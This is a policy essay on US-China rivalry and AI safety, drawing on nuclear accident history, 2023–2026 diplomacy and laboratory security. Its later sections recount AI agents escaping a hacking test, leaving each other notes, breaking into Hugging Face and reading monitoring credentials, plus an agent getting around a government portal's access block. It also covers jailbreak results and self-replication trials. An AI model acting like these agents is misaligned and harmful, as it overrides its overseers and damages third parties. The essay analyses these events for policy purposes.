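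Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that the findings on reliable organisations have limited use for complex, high-risk systems. One likely reason is that an aircraft carrier's crew soon learns what goes wrong by launching and landing aircraft every day, while nobody can rehearse a nuclear war under real conditions.

Rivalry made accidents harder to contain because commanders had only minutes to decide whether a warning was real. But it also kept them attentive. The Strategic Air Command got capable officers and generous funding because leaders thought a Soviet attack was possible. In August 2007, long after the Soviet Union had collapsed, an American crew flew six cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana without knowing they carried nuclear warheads, and nobody noticed the warheads were missing for about 36 hours.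 If rivalry had kept standards up, reducing it would not always reduce mistakes. The 2007 error was less dangerous than it would have been during the Cold War, though, partly because no one was waiting for signs of an attack.

### Helping an enemy avoid accidents

An accident in a rival's arsenal could start a war, so a state has a reason to help its rival prevent accidents. But the help might reveal secrets or make the rival's weapons more usable. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that whether states share nuclear safety technology despite this risk depends heavily on how complex the technology is. A state can explain a simple device in a speech or a paper. To transfer a complex one, engineers from both sides must work together and pass on skills that nobody has written down. That takes trust and reveals more about how each side builds its weapons.

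| Country | What the United States shared | What it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | The idea of coded locks, partly through a public speech by a Pentagon official in December 1962 | Detailed designs |
| China, 1990s | Laboratory contacts on guarding and tracking nuclear material | PALs, which Chinese scientists had asked about |
| Russia, 1990s and after | Long-running exchanges on warhead safety and security | Sensitive details of weapon design |
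| Pakistan, after 2001 | Money, training and equipment for guarding weapons | PALs |

By the 1990s engineers were building PALs deep inside the warhead, so explaining how one worked would have revealed part of the weapon's design. This supports Ding's argument, because an idea that an official could describe publicly in 1962 had become too sensitive to share. But politics could also explain much of this pattern. Russia received the most help when it was hardly an enemy, and the contacts with China ended in 1999 amid accusations of nuclear espionage. There are too few cases to separate the two explanations.

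Help can also backfire. Sagan warned in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* that making a new nuclear state's weapons safer could lead it to believe it could safely keep a large arsenal on high alert.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the PAL example to AI. It suggests that the United States may again have an interest in keeping a competitor safer, but that technical help could also speed up Chinese AI. Talks about risk management or incident reporting would be a safer start. Ding's distinction supports the same approach. Two governments could exchange a written procedure for shutting down a misbehaving system, but sharing a method of training a model to be honest might require engineers from both sides to work on the model itself.

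Other industries have experience with incident reporting. Ding told AI2050, a research programme that funds his work, that nuclear plant operators formed a world association after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Operators share their failures there in private, because they would be less willing to report them if the public could see the data. They have a reason to help weak members, because one accident damages every operator's reputation. Ding thought AI lacked a comparable accident to organise around, but he gave the interview before the attack on Hugging Face, in which a system acted out of control, though it killed nobody.

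These contacts also depend on governments keeping them going. The United States and China opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing ten years ago. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear threats, says strategic competition has since derailed official engagement. Experts from the two countries still met there in July 2026.

### From bombs to AI

The clearest parallel with AI is the danger of keeping powerful systems ready for immediate use. The Pentagon lists 32 serious accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. Thirty happened in the 18 years up to the Thule accident and only two in the following 12, although the Soviet Union remained an enemy throughout. The end of airborne alert doesn't explain the whole drop, since missiles were also replacing bombers and weapons were getting safer. But the drop suggests that the risk of accidents depended more on how the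 armed forces kept their weapons than on how hostile the two states were. An army could likewise give an AI system permanent authority over its networks to save minutes in a crisis, or grant that authority only when needed. If conflict raises the chance that a misaligned system gains access, permanent authority is a likely reason.

Secrecy is another parallel. American officials kept many details of Goldsboro classified for decades, and Carlson struggled to get accident data even from his own country's armed forces. AI developers working for a government at war might also be unable to warn others about a fault. The public learned of the attack on Hugging Face within weeks, but a classified programme would have had good reason to hide it.

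The comparison with nuclear weapons is limited because a bomb does not try to escape. Goldsboro's last switch stayed on "safe" because nothing was trying to turn it. Independent safeguards can reduce the risk of an accident to almost nothing, but a capable misaligned system could look for a flaw that would let it past all of them. Nuclear history therefore provides considerable evidence about how systems gain dangerous access, but almost none about whether a takeover attempt would succeed.

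People also feared the bomb from the start because they had seen what happened to Hiroshima, and a government gained nothing from its own weapon exploding on its own territory. Many officials today doubt that AI could escape control at all, and they want to use it every day, whereas governments wanted the bomb mostly as a threat. Officials may therefore accept smaller safety margins for AI than their predecessors did for nuclear weapons. However, engineers can test an AI system thousands of times in simulation, while Sandia could not realistically crash armed bombers to see which switches failed. If developers did this testing, AI could benefit from the kind of constant practice that makes aircraft carriers fairly safe.

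### What one surviving history can prove

No nuclear weapon has destroyed a city by accident. This is weak evidence that the safeguards were good, though the American officials who put off repairs in the 1970s drew that conclusion from it. If the yearly chance of such a disaster during the Cold War was 0.1%, the chance of avoiding one from the first Soviet test in 1949 to the end of the Soviet Union in 1991 was about 96%. If the yearly chance was 2%, the chance of avoiding one was about 43%. Someone who started out thinking these two rates equally likely should, after 42 years without a disaster, raise the probability of the lower rate only from 50% to about 69%.

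Counting accidents doesn't help much in estimating the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion. Even if all 32 accidents on the Pentagon's list had been equally dangerous, the fact that none caused a nuclear explosion would be consistent with a chance of almost 9% per accident, at the usual 95% confidence level. Many of the early bombs had no core in them and could not have caused a nuclear explosion. If only 16 accidents posed any danger, the upper limit rises to about 17%.

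The absence of a nuclear war is harder still to interpret. Historians would have survived an accidental nuclear explosion in North Carolina to write about it, but very few might have survived an all-out war. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argue that people tend to underestimate the risk of catastrophes that would have prevented them from existing, because they can only look back on a history without such catastrophes. Philosophers disagree about how far to correct for this. The same problem would affect evidence about AI, because if rivalry did lead to a takeover, there might be no one left to look back on it.

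Near misses are better evidence because people survive to describe them. The reports from Goldsboro and Thule show how fear of a surprise attack put armed bombers in the air and how single events defeated several safeguards. They would show this even if the last switch had failed. For AI, the Cold War is therefore most useful as evidence that rivalry can increase exposure to accidents, and that governments can remove some of that exposure while the rivalry continues. It can't show how likely the final disaster was, or whether friendlier superpowers would have avoided these accidents, because there was only one Cold War.

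## US-China tension and AI safety policy, 2023 to 2026

The US-China rivalry over AI is easier to follow than the Cold War because officials on both sides have explained many of their decisions in public. Between 2023 and 2026, they repealed or postponed some safety measures and agreed on others, while trade and technology disputes continued. These decisions are some evidence of how tension affects safety policy, but officials' stated reasons may not be their real ones, and few of the decisions had a single cause.

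### American rules

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the main federal attempt to oversee powerful AI models. It required developers to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and to share their safety test results. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later he signed a replacement that made "global AI dominance" official policy.

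Tension with China probably had little to do with Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order on AI. The Republican platform of July 2024 had already promised the repeal, on the grounds that the order held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI, and Trump's replacement order did not name China. The repeal also did limited damage to safety policy. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 requiring regular reports from AI developers but had not finished it, and Biden's order never gave officials the power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

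Rivalry was more prominent in later decisions. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", and warned other countries against AI partnerships with authoritarian governments. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's closing statement, which China signed.

In July 2025 the White House published its AI action plan, *Winning the Race*, which opens by declaring that the United States is racing for global dominance. The plan recommended that agencies remove rules that hinder AI and consider how heavily a state regulates AI before giving it AI funding. It also recommended that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a research programme on how models work inside and how to control them, because armed forces can't easily use systems whose behaviour nobody can predict.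 The plan thus used rivalry to justify both looser rules for developers and research on misbehaving AI. The research was only a recommendation, since the plan came without a budget.

Trump used the same argument against state AI laws. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a team of lawyers to challenge them, saying the country was in a race with adversaries. Even so, since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state.

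In May 2026 Trump postponed an executive order on AI safety, citing China. This is the period's clearest case of a president delaying a safety measure because of the rivalry, though his general dislike of regulation might have led him to postpone it anyway. He repeated the reason in September, when he and Xi Jinping agreed on a way for their governments to warn each other about AI incidents. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

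By November Trump's tone was a little more cautious. At a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements and that "we have to watch it", according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* from VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. He had also said that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. On 20 November he announced that American companies could not build data centres abroad "because China will take all of them". In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), an interviewer played this remark to his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who had not yet discussed it with him but thought the president was worried about moving technology offshore.

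That policy wouldn't make any system safer by itself, but it would keep more of the world's AI computers within reach of American inspectors if Congress or a later president wanted inspections. Some members of Congress want much more. After a Meta executive warned about losing control of superintelligence, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. The Republicans had just lost ground in the midterm elections, and Bessent blamed part of a fall in share prices on investors' fear that the Democrats would slow data centre construction. Rivalry with China has shaped the administration's policy, but not everyone in American politics wants to hurry.

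### Beijing's position

The Chinese government has also rejected slowing down. A shared limit on the pace of AI development would keep China behind for as long as the limit lasted, and most of the government's influential advisers doubt that AGI is close.

China has adopted AI safety rules while refusing to slow development. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to assess its security and register their algorithms. Under a 2024 technical standard, they should test each model with a bank of forbidden questions and make sure it refuses at least 95% of them. Many of these questions concern politics and public order, so a model could pass the test and still pursue goals of its own. The government's *AI Safety Governance Framework* of September 2024 also lists loss of human control among possible future dangers.

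Chinese leaders also kept discussing AI safety when relations were at their worst. In April 2025, with American tariffs on most Chinese goods at 145%, Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, that AI brought both unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks. In July, three days after the White House published *Winning the Race*, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. The proposal made China look like the more responsible power, which was probably part of the aim. A rival's refusal to discuss safety can give a government a reason to talk about it more, but such statements are easy to make and don't bind Chinese developers.

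### What Chinese developers do

Chinese companies have made safety promises similar to those of American ones. Zhipu was among the 16 companies that signed voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised to define an intolerable level of risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a domestic set of commitments. They promised to test their models by attacking them, to maintain safety teams and to be more open about their work. They signed even though the United States had tightened its controls on chip exports that same month.

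Chinese developers' published safety practices are weaker than their promises. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, graded eight AI developers. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, C+. DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai) received a D, and Alibaba a D−. Meta and xAI also received a D, so the Chinese companies' low grades may not reflect anything specific to China. The grades also depend heavily on what companies publish, so a company that tests its models but doesn't release the results would do badly.

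Direct tests show a similar pattern for misuse. In September 2025 CAISI, the renamed American safety institute, tested several models with a common method of getting around safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. AI agents built on DeepSeek's models were also far more likely to obey malicious instructions planted by a third party. CAISI's task includes assessing foreign competitors, so it had an interest in the result. Its tests also measured how easily people can misuse a model, not whether the model has harmful goals of its own.

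Some Chinese researchers study loss of control. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai gave models tools and told them to copy themselves. An Alibaba model produced a separate working copy in 90% of trials, and a Meta model did so in 50%. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework that sets risk levels at which a developer should stop. The risks it covers include AI that deceives people or escapes control.

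Chinese law and the limits of Chinese models explain the gap between these researchers and the companies better than tension with the United States does. The law makes companies concentrate on content, and tests for dangerous abilities seem less urgent because the companies' models have mostly been less capable than the leading American ones. Chip shortages may add to the problem, since processors running safety tests cannot be used for training. Tension does keep the two industries apart, however. The Frontier Model Forum, through which leading developers share safety findings, has only American members. If a member finds a fault in its own models, a Chinese model may have the same fault, and its developer would have to find it alone.

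### Talks between 2023 and 2024

Britain invited China to the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, despite objections from some British politicians. China and the United States both signed the summit's declaration, which warned of serious or even catastrophic harm. It also mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which comes close to describing misaligned AI. The signatories promised to keep studying the danger but did not agree to any limits on AI development.

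Two weeks later Biden and Xi met in California and agreed to hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They did not hold a second round under Biden. Tension probably limited what the talks could achieve, since each delegation spent part of the day on its grievances.

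Biden and Xi agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither had to give anything up, because no government was known to want to hand that decision to software and the statement included no way to verify compliance. Still, it put both leaders on record, so an official who later proposed an automated launch system would have to justify contradicting the president's stated position.

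### The turn in 2026

The two governments returned to the subject when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Bessent, who runs economic relations with China and shares responsibility for AI policy, said on 14 May that they would set up a protocol for AI safety. CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) quotes him as saying that the talks were possible because the United States was "in the lead". The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that he doubted the talks would happen if China were ahead. He expected the Americans to write their own practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world".

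Bessent was also worried that month about AI's growing skill at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic's Mythos model had reached a new level, and he expected similar jumps from Google and OpenAI. The Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to repair weaknesses before anyone exploited them.

Relations did not improve steadily after that. In July a person familiar with the trade talks accused China of taking measures that put American companies at risk, and warned that further escalation would "have consequences" (Axios, *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk*, 2026). In early September, weeks before Xi was due in Washington, Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, 2026). He was also the official negotiating safety measures with China.

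Xi's visit ended on 25 September with an agreement to hold regular talks and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The name overstates the agreement, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. According to Mint, Chinese officials said only that they respected the American wording.

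Bessent described the plan in a speech in New York on 10 November. The two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" of the technology. They would also have a direct channel through which either could quickly warn the other about a serious incident involving its models (Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026)). He also said that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries.

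Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a newspaper the Communist Party controls. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

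This would cover far more than the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but it is much vaguer. VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting includes it, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how it would work. Bessent did not say what counts as a major operation. An officer who approves a hundred targets an hour on a machine's recommendation is involved in each decision but has little control over it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on such recommendations under the pressure of war.

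### What an incident channel could do

If an American company's AI agents broke out of a test and shut down a Chinese port, Chinese officials would first suspect the American government and might retaliate. A warning from Washington could prevent retaliation. Such a warning matters because of the tension between the two countries, since a friendly government would be less likely to suspect an attack. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow was meant to prevent the same kind of misunderstanding.

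Tension also makes the warning harder to believe. Suppose, using invented figures, that Chinese officials initially see a 20% chance that the attack was an accident. They expect the Americans to make an honest call in 90% of accidents, and to make the same call as a cover story in 30% of deliberate attacks. After the call, the chance of an accident rises to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.24), or about 43%. If they expected a false call in only 5% of deliberate attacks, it would rise to about 82%. A channel therefore needs more than a phone line. Logs from the escaped agents, or a history of honest warnings about small incidents, would make a call more convincing.

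Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA before the November talks that each government first needs a domestic system that makes its big AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two must then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought a likely trigger for notification was an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA he expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital.

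Under Triolo's threshold, the governments would have exchanged warnings several times in 2026. Under Chan's, they might go years without exchanging one, and officials would first use the channel in the middle of a crisis.

The domestic requirement is also a problem for Washington. Trump revoked Biden's reporting rules in 2025, and the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. California's law sends reports to the state government. If the federal government can't require companies to report an incident, it may have nothing to pass on to Beijing until the incident is in the news. The decision to revoke the rules had little to do with China, but it could weaken an agreement between the two countries.

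None of the measures agreed in 2026 would make either country's AI less powerful or slow its development. Exchanging test methods could make it less likely that a misaligned system gains access, one of the three steps to a takeover, if developers use the methods. Human control of major military operations could also make this less likely in armed forces. The incident channel would mostly matter later, by helping the two governments recognise an escaped system and act against it before they blamed each other.

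### Chip controls and copied models

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. The two governments still made agreements around the times when one of them took a hostile step, which suggests that such disputes did not prevent work on safety.

| Talks or agreement | Hostile step close to it |
|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 1 November 2023 | The United States tightened its chip controls on 17 October |
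| Geneva talks, 14 May 2024 | Biden raised tariffs on Chinese electric cars and chips the same day |
| Lima statement, 16 November 2024 | New American chip controls on 2 December; China banned exports of several key minerals to the United States the next day |
| Shenzhen meeting, 19 November 2026 | New American rules on chips in foreign data centres on 16 November |

This shows that the two can go together, but not that the disputes are harmless. Hostile steps have been so frequent that almost any date falls near one. Geneva also shows that a dispute can take over a meeting about something else.

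The November 2026 rules were meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips abroad. They require licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries but exempt companies based in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but China did not mention chips in its account of the meeting. Bessent said competition would not affect the understanding on military AI.

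The thaw also affected the chip controls. Trump reportedly put off tougher limits before his trip, and told reporters, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there." Tension over chips may not stop safety talks, but the wish for a successful summit can loosen the controls. The effect on safety is unclear. Looser controls shorten the American lead, but they may also make China feel less cornered and give it less reason to rush.

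Copying is a more direct obstacle to exchange. One form is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a better model's answers. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in January 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It warned that copies made this way could lack the original's safeguards. The accusations came from competitors with a commercial interest, and Anthropic had stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies in 2025.

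Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Safety researchers want to see this text because it can show that a model is planning to deceive. It is also excellent training material for rivals, so companies that fear copying have a reason to hide it. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it cited competitive advantage among its reasons for not showing users the full text. Governments can probably share questions and procedures for testing models without revealing this material. Letting Chinese evaluators examine an American model's reasoning, or Americans examine a Chinese one's, would be much harder.

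After Shenzhen, Bessent called the American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. On that view, poor safeguards in a Chinese model are a reason for the US to go faster, but they could equally be a reason to help the developer improve them.

### Fear of AI or a general thaw

Observers disagree about what brought the two governments back to AI safety in 2026. Some point to the dangers of AI itself. VOA's report on the channel presents the break-ins by OpenAI's agents that summer as the kind of danger the channel was meant to address, and Bessent said the dialogue would guard against shared risks. If these dangers did bring the governments back, that supports the common-enemy hypothesis.

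Mint described the September understanding on AI as part of a broader attempt to stabilise relations. The same summit produced a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods from each side, and the two governments extended their trade truce to January 2027. Trump and Xi were due to meet four times within the year. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said both sides might want to build trust by starting with something relatively easy, like farm trade (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). A promise to talk about AI accidents is also relatively easy to make when it includes no details.

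Beijing may also have wanted to stop a spiral of American export controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thought this was the purpose of China's friendliness in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China could be accepting talks on AI safety partly in exchange for calmer relations. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used to work on the National Security Council, thought September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. He said China was close enough behind the United States to believe it could catch up.

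The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents can't have started the talks, which rules out the simplest version of the first explanation. The two governments were already discussing a safety protocol in May, two months before the attack. The attack may have shaped the talks, since the incident channel came after it. But Mythos had already alarmed American officials by May, and the thaw had begun even earlier, when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025. Both possible causes were therefore present by the time the agreements came.

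Earlier years help a little.

| Period | Relations | Alarming AI events | Official AI safety contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to 2024 | Partial thaw | Warnings from scientists, no major incident | One round of talks and the Lima statement |
| Spring 2025 | Trade war | No major incident | No known talks |
| 2026 | Thaw | Mythos, then break-ins by AI agents | Dialogue, incident channel, military understanding |

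In 2023 and 2024, a thaw in relations was enough to bring about talks without a major incident, which supports the second explanation. The agreements of 2026 went further, which might be due to fear, two more years of progress in AI, or a president who likes to announce deals. We can't separate these causes with only three periods to compare, particularly since the American government changed between the first and the second.

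The record so far lacks a period when relations are bad and AI systems are misbehaving in public. Such a period would show whether a shared danger can bring hostile governments together when they have no other reason to talk. It may come soon, since the trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) already saw the new chip rules and the unfinished tariff deal as tests of the détente. Trump also tied the thaw to the two leaders personally when he told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". If relations break down and officials still use the incident channel, fear of AI will look like the better explanation for their cooperation. If the channel lapses, as the Geneva talks did, the thaw was probably the main reason for it.

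## Security hardening, suspicion and hostile testing

Safety talks may lapse when relations between states worsen, but distrust could also protect people. A government that expects spies and saboteurs will guard its AI systems, which should make it harder for those systems to escape. This is the best argument that conflict lowers the risk of a takeover, and it has four premises.

1. Rivals fear theft and sabotage, so they protect their models and computers.
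2. The same protections obstruct an AI that acts on its own.
3. Intelligence services watch for unusual activity, so they would notice an AI that got out.
4. Each side looks for faults in the other's systems, and the owners then repair them.

Suppose Chinese hackers try every month to steal an American company's best model. The company cuts its training computers off from the internet, lets only a few people access the model's weights, and hires guards and analysts. A year later, the model tries to copy itself to a server abroad and runs into the barriers meant for the hackers. Without the hacking attempts, the company might have saved the money, and the model might have succeeded in copying itself.

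### How well laboratories guard their models

In a 2024 report for RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed five security levels (SL1 to SL5) for model weights. The report identifies 38 ways to attack a developer and estimates which attackers could manage each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-authored the report.

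| Level | Attackers the protections should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Skilled hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised criminals, and people working inside the company |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading intelligence services |
| SL5 | A leading state that makes the theft a top priority |

Nobody outside the leading laboratories knows exactly which security levels they meet. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that the levels were "not publicly stated anywhere" and could offer only an estimate. The standard that Anthropic adopted in May 2025 for its most capable models aimed to stop criminal groups and corporate spies but did not cover determined state attackers or sophisticated insiders, which would put it at about SL2 or SL3. In July 2026 OpenAI's own agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters,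 so at least that part of its network fell short of SL3's aim of stopping insiders.

Conflict could make the most difference at the upper levels of security. Any company has a commercial reason to keep out criminals and competitors, even if all states are on good terms. Few would pay to keep out a foreign intelligence service unless their government feared one and helped with the cost.

The levels have little bearing on models whose weights anyone can download. Many leading Chinese models are of this kind, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, so their developers have no need to protect those weights from theft. The first premise therefore describes American companies better than Chinese ones.

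### Which protections also restrain the AI

Some protections, such as a cap on how much data can leave a building, work equally well against a thief stealing a model's weights and a model copying out its own. If the weights fill 2,000 gigabytes and only 2 gigabytes a day can leave (invented figures), either would need almost three years. Other protections do nothing to restrain a system that is already running.

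| Protection | Against a foreign thief | Against the AI itself |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on outgoing data | Strong | Strong against escape, weak against harm done from inside |
| No internet connection | Strong | Strong as long as the barrier holds |
| Encrypted storage of weights | Strong | None once the model is running |
| Background checks on staff | Moderate | None |
| Narrow permissions for each user | Moderate | Strong if AI systems count as users |
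| Activity logs that people review | Moderate | Strong if the AI can't alter them |

The protections that best restrain an AI also guard against dishonest employees. An AI that writes a laboratory's code is more like an employee than an outside intruder, because it has permission to use the laboratory's systems.

The Manhattan Project shows that secrecy can work against outsiders and still fail against insiders. Most of the project's workers didn't know what they were making, and Germany learned almost nothing about it. But Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave Soviet intelligence the design of the plutonium bomb. He had passed the security checks and needed the information for his work. British and American investigators identified him only in 1949, after codebreakers had read wartime Soviet messages.

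Copying a rival's know-how is easier still, because someone can pass on a method for building better AI in a brief conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes five security levels for these methods too, and identifies 44 ways to obtain them. Protecting them mainly means controlling what people tell each other, which does little to restrain an AI.

Much of the security hardening that rivalry prompted in 2026 also did little to guard against AI systems themselves. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of extracting the abilities of American models (The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026). Anthropic described stronger defences against such copying in October, and developers obscured more of their models' written reasoning (Tom's Hardware's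 *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). These steps make it harder for customers to copy a model, but they don't limit what the model can do inside the company.

Suspicion of foreign AI leaves a similar gap. When NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* appeared in 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". An agency that took his advice would keep Chinese models off its network and probably install American ones. It would avoid the Chinese models' hidden faults, but it might check the American ones less carefully because it trusts the supplier.

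### The break-ins of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face tested whether ordinary security can catch AI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking a test of hacking skill on isolated computers, with some safeguards switched off. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks left notes for each other in an internal software store, found a way through it to the internet, and went looking for answers at Hugging Face.

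OpenAI had several warnings before agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool flagged a scan of the internal network. Staff traced it to the test and advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. After another alarm on 5 July, staff took the software store offline and revoked the agents' credentials, but the tests resumed on 7 July and agents were back on the internet the next day.

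According to Cyber Daily, Hugging Face found and contained the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible, and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. After a third alarm on 19 July, OpenAI's staff found files containing Hugging Face credentials. When they warned Hugging Face on 20 July, it had already replaced two of the credentials, and the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same attack.

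Ordinary security tools thus raised the alarm three times, which supports the second premise. The response was the weak point, because the staff who handled the June alarm knew the activity came from their own company's test and let it continue. They probably would not have done so for a Chinese hacker.

OpenAI also had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This probably overstates how well the software would have worked, because OpenAI had improved it with hindsight. Monitoring tools can also become targets. The agents read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)).

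The second case took much longer to discover. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines was refused access by an Australian government website with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance programme. It got around the restriction, read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). The government said the agent had not reached personal medical records. OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August while reviewing its models' past behaviour, and on 10 September it emailed a public mailbox for reporting security flaws.

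| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| Who noticed first | The victim | The developer |
| Developer told the victim | 20 July, 9 days after the break-in began | 10 September, 84 days after the break-in |
| Response | OpenAI shut down the models and tightened its test systems | Australia set up a taskforce and a legal review |

OpenAI told Australia that it had spent the time between discovering the intrusion and giving notice of it "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed it (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). The agency that runs the portal told the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's electronic intelligence agency, about the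 intrusion on 15 September.

This counts against the third premise, since companies made both discoveries. But intelligence services concentrate on military networks and power grids, and a website of medical statistics is a low priority for them. They might have caught an agent that broke into a missile base.

After July, OpenAI isolated its test computers more strictly, restricted their internet access, and required monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. For the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Even so, another agent got past an internet filter in September.

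OpenAI made these changes after an accident, not out of fear of China, and it would have had the same reasons to make them if the United States and China had been friends. Years of rivalry might have led OpenAI to build stronger barriers before the accident, but they had not done so by July 2026.

### Governments testing each other's models

A rival has reasons to find faults that a developer would prefer to overlook. DeepSeek's own results put its V4 Pro model level with American models released about two months earlier. CAISI (2026), the renamed American institute, used some tests that were not public and put the model about eight months behind. Hostile testers can be biased too, but they are unlikely to repeat the developer's promotional claims.

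By August 2026, CAISI had published five reports on Chinese models, according to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security essay by a former State Department official.

| Model and date | What CAISI tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Three DeepSeek models, September 2025 | Ability, cost, security, political bias | Agents 12 times as likely as American ones to obey planted malicious instructions |
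| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Ability and cost | About eight months behind |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Ability, security, safeguards | No public hijacking attack worked, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building hacking tools |
| Kimi K3, July 2026, with Britain | Hacking ability | Reached step 17 of a simulated network attack on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models |

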